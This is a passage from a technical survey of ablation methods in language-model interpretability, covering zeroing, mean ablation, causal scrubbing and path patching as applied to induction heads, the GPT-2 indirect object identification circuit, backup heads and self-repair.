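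Kryvosheieva and colleagues used contrasting sentences to find the units, but tested them by setting their activations to zero. Zeroing the selected 1% lowered the models' accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for a random 1%. The drop ranged from 0.76 points for DeepSeek to 20.91 for Gemma. The 7.61-point average comes from zeroing each phenomenon's own units, so it doesn't show whether units shared by several types of agreement are important for all of them. The team describes its analyses as mainly correlational.

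They repeated the test with what they call mean ablation, and the advantage over random units shrank. Ablating the selected units now lowered accuracy by 7.88 points, and ablating random ones lowered it by 5.82. But the replacement value was a single mean over all units in all layers, so it could be far from the usual value of any particular unit. In five of the seven models, this mean was almost exactly zero, and the two tests gave nearly identical results for the selected units. In GPT-2, whose mean was often clearly different from zero, the correlation between the two sets of accuracy drops was only 0.54.

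## Induction heads tested by zeroing, resampling and path patching

Finlayson and colleagues could not tell which of GPT-2's attention heads carry information about a subject's number to the verb. Induction heads are easier to test because researchers have a detailed account of their inputs, their outputs and the earlier heads they depend on. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested this account by zeroing heads, resampling their outputs and patching single paths.

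### What an induction head does

An induction head completes repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the head raises the probability of B when A appears again. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a prompt containing only the token "N", for which GPT-2 predicts common continuations such as "athan" or "ancy". After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it assigns a much higher probability to "athan".

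Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in a transformer with two layers of attention and no MLPs, and worked out that each one needs help from a head in the first layer. In the example, the simplest version of the mechanism works like this:

1. At "athan", a *previous-token head* in the first layer attends one position back and adds a vector that means "the token before this one is N".
2. At the final "N", the induction head in the second layer forms a query for "N". The key at "athan" contains the vector from step 1, so query and key match, and the head attends to "athan".
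3. The head copies "athan" to the final position in a form that raises its logit.

Elhage and colleagues call step 2 K-composition, because the first head's output feeds into the second head's keys. A head's output can also feed into a later head's queries (Q-composition) or values (V-composition). A one-layer model can't form induction heads, because a head in the first layer only compares the tokens at two positions and has no information about what came before either of them.

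When an induction head finds no match, it attends to the first token of the text and writes very little.

The mechanism is hard to verify in large models, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines induction heads by their behavior. In a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the previous copy of the current token, and raises the logit of the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The paper also reports signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it.

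### Zeroing heads with attention patterns frozen

Elhage and colleagues used zeros to find out whether V-composition matters in their two-layer model. No single activation represents a chain of two heads, so they could not simply set one to zero. They ran the model repeatedly instead:

1. Run the model and save all its attention patterns.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. The loss now reflects only the direct path from each token to the prediction.
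3. Run it with the same patterns again, adding the outputs saved in step 2. The heads computed these from the original tokens alone, so the loss now includes the work of single heads but no chains.
4. Run it once more with the outputs saved in step 3. This adds the chains of two heads and restores the full two-layer model.

The drop in loss from one run to the next measures how much the added terms contribute. Chains of two heads contributed little, and among single heads, those in the second layer seemed most worth studying.

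Olsson and colleagues adapted this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* to remove one head at a time. In a *full* ablation, they set the head's output to zero and let everything after it change. In a *pattern-preserving* ablation, they also made the later heads use the attention patterns from the intact run. The head then no longer affects what later heads write, but it still affects where they look. The two methods can give opposite results for a previous-token head, as the "Nathan" example shows:

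| Head set to zero | Full ablation | Pattern-preserving ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | The induction head can't find "athan", so it doesn't copy it | The induction head still attends to "athan" and copies it |
| Induction head | Nothing copies "athan" | Nothing copies "athan" |

Pattern-preserving ablation therefore measures a head's direct effect on the prediction plus its effect through the values of later heads. It leaves out effects through Q-composition and K-composition, including the link that the induction mechanism depends on.

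The result of zeroing a head is easy to interpret in a model without MLPs. If the attention patterns are held fixed, each head is a linear function of its input. Apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation, zeroing a head then subtracts from the logits exactly the terms that pass through it. Such a model has little else that an unusual activation could disturb.

A gradient-based importance score can miss the same link. Elhage and colleagues point out that when an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to a key barely changes that attention. For an attention weight *p*, the slope is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99. A score like the one Michel and colleagues used could therefore rank a previous-token head low because that head helps the induction head attend so strongly to one token.

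### The effect on in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues studied how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, which they defined as a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They scored this ability as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Early in training, the score rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period. A score of 0.4 means that the geometric mean of the probability the model gives the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

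The team ran more than 50,000 ablations on small models with one to six layers, measuring the loss on 10,000 texts, and mainly reported results from the pattern-preserving ablations. In the models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads from the time the heads formed until the end of training.

Removing most other heads raised the score, which is the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500. The score can rise even when the model gets worse at both positions. Suppose that removing a head raises the loss by 0.3 at token 50 but by only 0.1 at token 500, where the model can partly make up for the missing head by copying from the text. A score of 0.4 would then rise to 0.6.

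Using a difference between two positions also gives some protection against the usual problem with zeroing a head, which is that it can remove a constant that later layers need. If removing the constant does equal damage at both positions, the score stays the same. Zero is also a fairly natural value for an induction head, which writes very little when it finds no match.

The team was less confident about models with MLPs, where it considered the evidence only suggestive. Zeroing a head might shift the input to an MLP and disrupt its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role. An MLP might also rely on two heads but work reasonably well with only one. The studies of BERT and translation models had the same problems with constants and redundancy. The team did not ablate heads in its larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

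Since the pattern-preserving results can't show that previous-token heads matter, other evidence has to support that step. The team trained models in which each key is a learned mixture of the key at its own position and the key one position earlier:

*k<sub>j</sub>*′ = *s* *k<sub>j</sub>* + (1 − *s*) *k<sub>j−1</sub>*, with *s* between 0 and 1

A head in such a model can match on the previous token without help from another head. In-context learning developed even in one-layer models, and earlier than before in two-layer ones. This is good evidence that access to the previous token is what one-layer models lack. But like retraining after pruning, the experiment shows what a model can learn, which may differ from what an existing model relies on.

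Neither Anthropic study credits earlier ablation work for its method. Elhage and colleagues describe multiplying an activation by zero as the ordinary way to ablate it. But they say they benefited from earlier research on attention patterns, and they credit Kobayashi and colleagues with introducing the weighting of attention by vector length. Olsson and colleagues compare zeroing a head to knocking out a gene. They cite the studies by Clark's and Voita's teams, but not those by Michel's or Kovaleva's.

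### Replacing a head's attention with an idealised pattern

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a more specific test in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. In two-layer models without MLPs, Redwood replaced a head's attention scores with the ones it would have if the simple account were exactly right. They then asked how much of the damage from ablating the head this avoided:

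share recovered = (*L*<sub>ablated</sub> − *L*<sub>idealised</sub>) / (*L*<sub>ablated</sub> − *L*<sub>intact</sub>)

Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss, so the simple account of that head was almost perfect. The simple account of the induction head was clearly incomplete. Making it attend only to the first token and to exact matches of the form A B … A recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens, where the head completes A B … A B … with whatever followed the first time, recovered another 10%.

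These percentages depend on the baseline, and an ablation that does unnecessary damage makes every explanation look better. Suppose the loss is 3.00 for the intact model, 3.14 for the model with the idealised pattern and 3.40 for the ablated model. The idealised pattern then recovers 0.26/0.40, or 65%, of the loss increase caused by ablation. If a harsher ablation raised the loss to 4.00, the same pattern would recover 0.86/1.00, or 86%.

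### Resampling with causal scrubbing

In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed a general way to test such explanations by resampling activations. They thought that replacing activations with either zeros or means takes a model too far from its real activations.

The choice between zeroing, averaging and resampling a head's output matters more for previous-token heads than for induction heads, which often write almost nothing anyway. A previous-token head writes something different at every position. Zeroing its output leaves a key with no information about the previous token, and using its mean output leaves a blend of all the tokens that might have come before, neither of which the head normally produces. Replacing its output with one from another text gives the induction head a normal but incorrect signal, such as one indicating that the previous token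 is "Mary".

To test a hypothesis, the researchers first rewrite the model as an equivalent set of smaller parts, so that they can treat each claimed connection separately. They then state which parts don't matter for the behaviour and replace those parts' activations with the ones from another text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should do as well as before. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, they drew one other text for each text they tested and measured the percentage of the loss that the hypothesis recovered.

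A hypothesis can also be about what a part represents, for example that the previous-token head passes on only the identity of the previous token. If this is right, the researchers can replace the head's output with its output from any text that has the same token in that place, and the model's performance should not change. Causal scrubbing resembles the interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues, except that they changed a component that was supposed to matter and predicted the new answer, while causal scrubbing makes changes that are supposed to be harmless.

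An explanation can recover a high percentage of the loss and still be poor. Redwood also applied the method to a small model that predicts whether brackets are balanced. Its final explanation recovered 72% of the loss, but the resulting model still had a loss of 1.22. A model that always gave a 26% chance of the brackets being balanced would have had a loss of only 0.573. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain that when a model is usually right and very confident, feeding it the wrong input produces an enormous loss, and even a poor explanation recovers most of that loss.

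### How path patching works

Path patching is a simpler special case of causal scrubbing that makes no claims about what each part represents. It first appeared in the 2022 study of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names in a sentence, which used it to measure the effect of one head on the queries, keys or values of later heads. Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues at Redwood Research extended it to any set of paths from input to output. Goldowsky-Dill had co-written the causal scrubbing study.

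Let *f*<sub>0</sub> and *f*<sub>1</sub> be the two layers of an attention-only model. Leaving out the final conversion to logits, its output for an input *x* is

*G*(*x*) = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) + *x*) + *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) + *x*

The input appears four times because there are four paths to the output: through both layers, through the second layer only, through the first only, and through neither. The experimenter can therefore treat each appearance as a separate input:

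*G*(*x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub>) = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*<sub>3</sub>) + *x*<sub>2</sub>) + *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *x*<sub>0</sub>

The test then has five steps:

1. Choose a reference text and a counterfactual text.
2. List the paths that the hypothesis says are important.
3. Make a separate copy of any component that feeds more than one later component, so that every path has its own copy of the input.
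4. Give the reference text to the important paths and the counterfactual text to all the others.
5. Compare the output with that of the intact model, and average the difference over many pairs of texts.

As a toy case, let *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) = 2*x* and *f*<sub>1</sub>(*z*) = *z*², with 1 as the reference input and 3 as the counterfactual one.

| What receives the counterfactual input | Calculation | Output |
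|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2 + 1)² + 2 + 1 | 12 |
| Only the path through both layers | (6 + 1)² + 2 + 1 | 52 |
| The first layer as a whole | (6 + 1)² + 6 + 1 | 56 |
| Everything | (6 + 3)² + 6 + 3 | 90 |

Patching the whole first layer changes the output by 44. Path patching splits this change into 40 that passes through the second layer and 4 that goes straight to the output.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure a hypothesis by the proportion it explains:

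1 − (average change under the hypothesis) / (average change when no path is important)

If the hypothesis is that the path through both layers doesn't matter, it explains 1 − 40/78, or about 49%. This percentage can be negative, and it is always 100% for a hypothesis that counts every path as important.

The experiments use the same counterfactual text for all the unimportant paths. If three heads carry the same information and a later component averages their outputs, taking all three outputs from one text gives an average that the model could really produce, whereas taking them from three different texts gives one that it probably never would, which may have odd effects later in the network.

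### Refining the induction hypothesis

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the method to a two-layer model with eight heads in each layer and no MLPs. They identified head 0-0 as a previous-token head and heads 1-5 and 1-6 as induction heads, with layers and heads numbered from 0. They used the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts as data and random other texts as counterfactuals. On their scale, 0% means that a hypothesis does no better than treating the two induction heads as irrelevant.

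The first hypothesis was the simple mechanism, in which an induction head's query depends only on the current token, its value only on the token it copies, and its key only on the previous-token head. Tested separately, these three claims explained 48.7%, 64.1% and 53.3%, respectively. Tested together, they explained only 28.2%.

Some first-layer heads put much of their attention on their own position, so they write a transformed copy of the token there. Induction heads could have learned to read both this copy and the original. Under the first hypothesis, the original came from the reference text and the copy from a different text, so an induction head could receive "N" and "store" as descriptions of the same token. Part of the low score may therefore come from this contradiction, not only from the loss of useful information.

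The team revised the hypothesis three times:

| Hypothesis | What it adds | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | – | 28.2% |
| Positional | Copies of the current token and the copied token made by first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Long | Matches on up to three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Final | A second function for head 1-5 | 73.5% |

The positional change raised the figure from 48.7% to 72.6% for the query and from 64.1% to 86.2% for the value. For the key, it rose only from about 53% to 55.8%, so earlier tokens seemed to matter there. The team found that several first-layer heads, particularly head 0-6, attend to a few recent tokens, which led to the third version.

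Other evidence supports this. Redwood's idealised pattern improved when it included two-token matches. Elhage and colleagues also corrected their diagram of how heads are connected, because of a software error. The new version shows two of their induction heads reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens, as well as from the previous-token head.

To find what the hypothesis still missed, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual tokens where the patched model differed from the original. The patched model did worse on words such as "Newport" that had already appeared in the text, even where induction would not predict them. They proposed that once certain tokens, such as names, have appeared, head 1-5 also raises the predicted probability that they will appear again, regardless of what comes before them. They called this parroting. On tokens for which induction is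 useful, the third version of the hypothesis explained about 76% of the change, leaving an average of 0.219 unexplained, compared with 0.907 when no path was treated as important. On tokens that repeat an earlier, uncommon token, it explained only 46%, leaving 0.777 out of 1.444 unexplained. Adding the paths needed for parroting produced the final version.

One of their examples also explains why they averaged absolute changes in loss. After "Newport Folk", the intact model predicts that "Folk" will follow the next "Newport", but the text continues with "Jazz". The patched model is worse at induction, so it does better on "Jazz". If improvements like this could cancel out worse predictions elsewhere, a hypothesis might look accurate even if it was wrong about many individual tokens.

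Raising the explained share of the effect from 28.2% to 73.5% required a more complicated hypothesis, and more than a quarter of the effect remained unexplained. The method also tests only whether a set of paths is sufficient, not whether it is complete. Suppose the output is whatever the majority of five identical heads produce. A hypothesis that names any three of them explains 100% of the effect, although all five do the same work. Redundancy, which made important heads look dispensable in single-head ablations, can therefore make an incomplete list of heads look complete.

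Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues place their method in the tradition of causal mediation analysis, citing work by Vig, Geiger, Finlayson and their colleagues. They note that Vig's team altered components thought to be important, whereas their own method alters the unimportant ones. They call zeroing heads a "well-known technique" but cite no source for it, and they do not cite the studies by Michel, Voita, Kovaleva and their colleagues.

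### Comparing patching with zeros and noise in GPT-2

The same team also compared patching to zero ablation and to adding random noise to a head's input. They gave prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 50-", with numbers from 0 to 100, to GPT-2 small. The model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. For each of its 144 heads, the team patched in activations from a prompt with a different number.

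Patching identified fewer heads than noise did. The table gives the probability that GPT-2 continues with a number of any size.

| Heads changed | Noise | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 5-6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6-1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All | 26.9% | 88.1% |

The team suggested that heads 5-6 and 6-1 help the model recognise that a number comes before the hyphen. Patching preserves this information because every prompt has a number there, but noise can destroy it.

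Only a few heads seemed to convey *which* number it was. When the team patched every head except 9-1 and 8-8, the model recovered 72.8% of the loss, and leaving eight heads unpatched raised this to 98.0%. The researchers thought patching kept activations closer to normal than noise or zeros would, but they acknowledged that no one can be certain which method is more accurate without knowing the true mechanism.

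### Zeroing in later studies

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, zeroed induction heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, on tasks where the prompt includes worked examples. Removing a small number of these heads lowered performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32%, which brought it close to chance. This extends the earlier result, which measured in-context learning by the loss at the 500th token instead of by task performance.

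*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) set the attention weights of induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B to zero. Removing one head made little difference on inputs that contained the target pattern, but removing more than three left the model unable to detect it. Several heads may do the same job, as in Michel and colleagues' translation model. But removing induction heads also easily broke the model, so some of the damage may have come from zeroing several heads at once.

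*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) controls for general damage by comparing zeroing the 2% of heads in each layer that behave most like induction heads with zeroing the same number of random heads. It describes leaving queries, keys and attention weights unchanged as common practice, but this applies only to the heads being removed. Later heads can still attend to different tokens unless the experimenter also freezes their patterns, so the procedure is closer to Olsson's full ablation than to the pattern-preserving one.

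Researchers sometimes want to measure how an intervention changes attention in later heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) studies sequences in which the correct next token depends on a wider context. Zeroing a single head that recognises the context made a later induction head much worse at attending to the right token. Freezing the attention patterns would have hidden this effect, because the induction head would have kept attending to the right token.

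## The indirect object identification circuit and its backup heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced path patching, examined how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so the team called the task indirect object identification (IOI). A simple way to solve it is to find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

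The team generated prompts from 15 templates, filling in first names, places and objects at random and putting the two names in either order. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

### A reference set with three names

Wang and colleagues considered knocking out heads by setting their outputs to zero, but chose mean ablation instead. They argued that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. They also found zero ablation noisy in practice, though they gave no figures. They compared mean ablation to a correction that Nanda and Lieberum had used earlier that year.

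The BERT-era studies had almost no influence on this decision. Wang's team cited Michel and colleagues once, for the observation that heads can be redundant, and did not cite the studies by Voita, Kovaleva or Clark and their colleagues. Wang's team credited Vig's team for path patching.

Replacing a head's output with its mean over a set of prompts removes only the information that varies among those prompts. One name occurs twice in every IOI prompt, so if a head signals this repetition, averaging its output over IOI prompts would preserve the signal that the ablation should remove. The team therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". These prompts have the same grammar but no repeated name and no single right answer.

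They also computed a separate mean for each template and position. The tenth token might be a name in one template and a verb in another, so averaging across templates would blend the two. The table shows what each baseline would leave in a head's output.

| Information in the output | Zero | Template mean, IOI prompts | Template mean, three-name prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which name the head is writing | Removed | Removed | Removed |
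| That one name is a repeat | Removed | Kept | Removed |
| That the head is writing some name | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| The grammatical role of the position | Removed | Kept | Kept |

A three-name prompt removes the evidence for "Mary" without adding any for "John". The contrasting prompts that Vig's and Finlayson's teams used do add evidence for the opposite answer, for example by changing "athlete" to "athletes".

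For knockouts, the team replaced a head's output with its mean over the reference set. For path patching, they copied the head's output from a single three-name prompt in that set.

### From the output back to the repeated name

The team worked backwards from the logits. At each step, they looked for earlier heads that fed directly into the ones they had already found, by patching only that connection and measuring the fall in the logit difference. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes. (The abstract of the conference version of *Interpretability in the Wild* counts 28.)

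| Class | Heads | Attention in the example | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9-6, 9-9, 10-0 | From "to" to "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 10-7, 11-10 | From "to" to "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7-3, 7-9, 8-6, 8-10 | From "to" to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0-1, 0-10, 3-0 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
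| Induction heads | 5-5, 5-8, 5-9, 6-9 | From the second "John" to "went" | Send the same signal by another route |
| Previous-token heads | 2-2, 4-11 | From "went" to the first "John" | Let the induction heads find "went" |
| Backup name movers | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Varies | Replace the name movers when those are missing |

Patching the three name movers caused the largest drops. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. The team also checked what these heads write, which the attention plots of 2019 left out. They took the residual stream at a name, after the first MLP, and computed what each head would write if it attended only there. For the name movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

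Patching heads 10-7 and 11-10 instead raised the logit difference. These heads attend to the same names but lower their logits. The team speculated that this keeps GPT-2 from being too confident when it is wrong.

A name mover copies whichever name it attends to, so the team next investigated why it attends to "Mary". They used path patching into the name movers' queries and identified the four S-inhibition heads. When they patched all four together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

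The four S-inhibition heads convey two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. To separate the signals, the team copied the heads' outputs from prompts that changed one signal or both. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
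| Names swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These values roughly fit the formula 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. Here *p* is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, while *t* is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the swap. Position therefore affects the logit difference more than twice as much as the name does. With both signals inverted, GPT-2's logit for "John" is higher than its logit for "Mary" by almost the original margin between "Mary" and "John". Zero or mean ablation would have removed the two signals together.

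The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. An ordinary induction head would raise the score of the token it attends to, but here that token is "went", which doesn't help in choosing a name. In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to where "John" first appeared. Altering the position signal in the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not the positions produced less than 8% of that drop.

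On repeated random tokens, heads 5-5 and 6-9 behave like the induction heads described by Olsson's team, but knowing this would not have been enough to predict what they do in the indirect object identification circuit.

The experiments left all the MLPs in place. GPT-2 could still do the task after losing any single MLP except the first, but knocking out all the later ones at once lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore can't do the task on their own.

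### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria. Let *F*(*M*) be the full model's average logit difference and *F*(*C*) the average with every head outside the circuit *C* mean-ablated.

*Faithfulness* measures how close *F*(*C*) is to *F*(*M*). The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the team reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. Re-tests showed that such figures depend on the ablation method. The study's numbers are also inconsistent, since an appendix gives the circuit's logit difference before any removals as 2.62, which is 74% of 3.56.

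A circuit can be faithful and still omit important heads. The team built a naive version with no backup heads, no negative name movers and fewer heads in some other classes. The gap between its logit difference and the whole model's was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's gap. Omitting the negative name movers raises the logit difference and omitting helpful heads lowers it, so the two effects can cancel out.

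*Completeness* is meant to catch such omissions. If an experimenter removes the same set of heads *K* from the circuit and from the full model, the two should still perform alike, so

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small for every *K*. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer and the circuit includes only one. Removing that route leaves the circuit with nothing, while the full model carries on with the other.

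Testing every *K* is impractical, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The team found small gaps for random subsets and whole classes of heads. But a greedy search, which repeatedly added the head that changed the circuit's score most, found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not explain them. The circuit is far from complete by this test, and the naive circuit did about as badly.

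*Minimality* tests whether every head is needed. For each head, the team looked for a set of other heads to remove first so that removing the head itself would change the logit difference. For instance, with the other S-inhibition heads removed, removing head 7-9 lowered the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24. Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value of 3.56, but this is a low threshold. Backup heads 9-0 and 11-9 each met it with a drop from 0.45 to 0.41. The criterion also counts changes in either direction. With the other two name movers removed, removing head 9-6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

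Another test changed only the input text, so unnatural activations cannot explain its result. If GPT-2 finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause more errors. The team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The result supports the role of duplicate detection in general but provides little evidence about which heads are responsible.

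### Removing the name movers

Most classes in the circuit contain several similar heads. The team knocked out all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any others. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although the knockout should have removed most of the preference for "Mary" if nothing else could copy names.

They repeated the path patching with the name movers still missing. Heads that had contributed little before now contributed the most, and negative head 10-7 had begun to favour the right name. The team selected eight heads that had an effect above 2% and belonged to no other class, a choice they acknowledged was arbitrary, and called them backup name movers. Four of them behave much like ordinary name movers. Of the other four, two copy both names equally, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John" and writes against it.

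Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this change in more detail in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They used one IOI template and replaced the name movers' outputs with zeros, so their figures differ somewhat from Wang's. The table shows how much each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference, leaving out its effects through later components. The last row also includes contributions from other parts of the model.

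| Source | Intact | Name movers zeroed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Total logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The backup heads tripled their contribution, but the other heads compensated for just as much of the loss. These other heads include the negative name movers. *Interpretability in the Wild* had already shown that they become less negative when the name movers are missing. *Copy Suppression* (2023) helped explain why by replacing only the input they receive from the name movers with activations from three-name prompts. The negative heads then stopped singling out "Mary", and the difference between their attention to the two names fell to 0.08 for head 10-7 and 0.0006 for head 11-10.

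The negative heads suppress a name partly because the name movers have promoted it. Without that promotion, they suppress it less, and the logit difference recovers even though no other head has started promoting the name in the name movers' place.

### Spare capacity or a response to the ablation?

Michel and colleagues had also found that removing one head usually made little difference, but that removing 15 together hurt performance more than the sum of their individual effects. The IOI heads show the same pattern. In Gong's experiments, zeroing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28 and zeroing the backups lowered it by 0.30. Zeroing all 11 heads together lowered it by 1.30, compared with a total of 0.67 from zeroing each one alone.

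Two arrangements could produce this pattern. In the first, several heads always do the same work, so the model has more heads than it needs. In the second, a head changes what it writes when another head is missing. Suppose the model's output is the sum of heads A and B, capped at 1. In the first arrangement, both always write 0.9. In the second, A writes 0.9, while B writes 0 if A is present and 0.9 if it isn't.

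| | Both present | A removed | A removed, B frozen at its earlier output | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Triggered backup | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary ablations barely distinguish the two arrangements because they leave B free to respond, but freezing B shows the difference clearly. Michel's team removed heads and measured translation quality or accuracy, so their results don't show which arrangement their models had. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) suggest that self-repair may explain why Michel's team could remove single heads with so little loss in performance, but they did not test this in BERT or the translation model.

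After zeroing the name movers in GPT-2, Gong and colleagues froze the eight backup heads at their outputs from the intact run, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backups must therefore be responding to the loss of the name movers. But they also contributed directly to the answer before the ablation, so they are partly spare capacity. Head 10-6, a typical backup, already puts 0.29 of its attention on the right name in the intact model but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. Zeroing the name movers raises that contribution to 0.21.

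### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, because a model trained with random parts switched off might learn to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed whole attention layers from other language models and tested factual recall. Later layers compensated even in models trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for the effect, though it might still strengthen it. McGrath's team also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely token, much as the negative name movers do.

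Both studies used narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads on ordinary text, in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They then compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's *direct effect*, the amount that its output adds straight to that logit:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

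If a head adds 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The same formula gives −0.28 + 2.52 = 2.24 for the logit difference in the table above. Freezing the eight backup heads removed 0.57 of this, or about a quarter, so most of the repair in the IOI task seems to come from elsewhere.

On ordinary text, the model showed self-repair for many heads in later layers, but the repair was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the model did better without a head that had been raising the correct token's score.

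Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair as well, although no attention or MLP layer comes after them. The remaining candidate was layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number *S* proportional to its length. If ablation changes this number to *S*′, then for a head with nothing but normalisation after it,

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

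A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. Normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the logit is 15, the ratio *S*/*S*′ is 1.02 and the head's direct effect falls by 0.5. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the self-repair is 0.29, even though no other component has changed its output.

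How often removing a head shortens the stream depends on the baseline that replaces the head's output. Among the 2% of tokens where one Pythia-160M head had its greatest direct effect, removing it shortened the stream on about 91% with resampling, 99% with means and 100% with zeros. Rushing and Nanda estimated that, across models, normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They capped extreme values to get this figure and treated it as a rough indication. Elsewhere they describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

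Individual MLP neurons also account for some of the repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This is called anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most to the repair of one head, out of 11,008 in the layer, often made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons responsible varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

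### Finding backups by removing heads twice

Self-repair makes backups hard to find by ordinary ablation, because removing one has little effect while the name movers are working. Gong and colleagues therefore measured each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already gone. They ranked heads by how much the effect grew:

score = size of effect without the name movers − size of effect with them

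The size of an effect is the variance of the changes in all the logits, weighted by the probabilities that the intact model gives to the tokens. The experimenter therefore doesn't need to specify which name is correct, but does need to specify which heads to remove first.

The team tested whether the score ranked Wang's eight backup heads above the other 133 candidates. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Chance is 0.5. They repeated the test with four baselines.

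| Replacement value | Single ablation | Conditional co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
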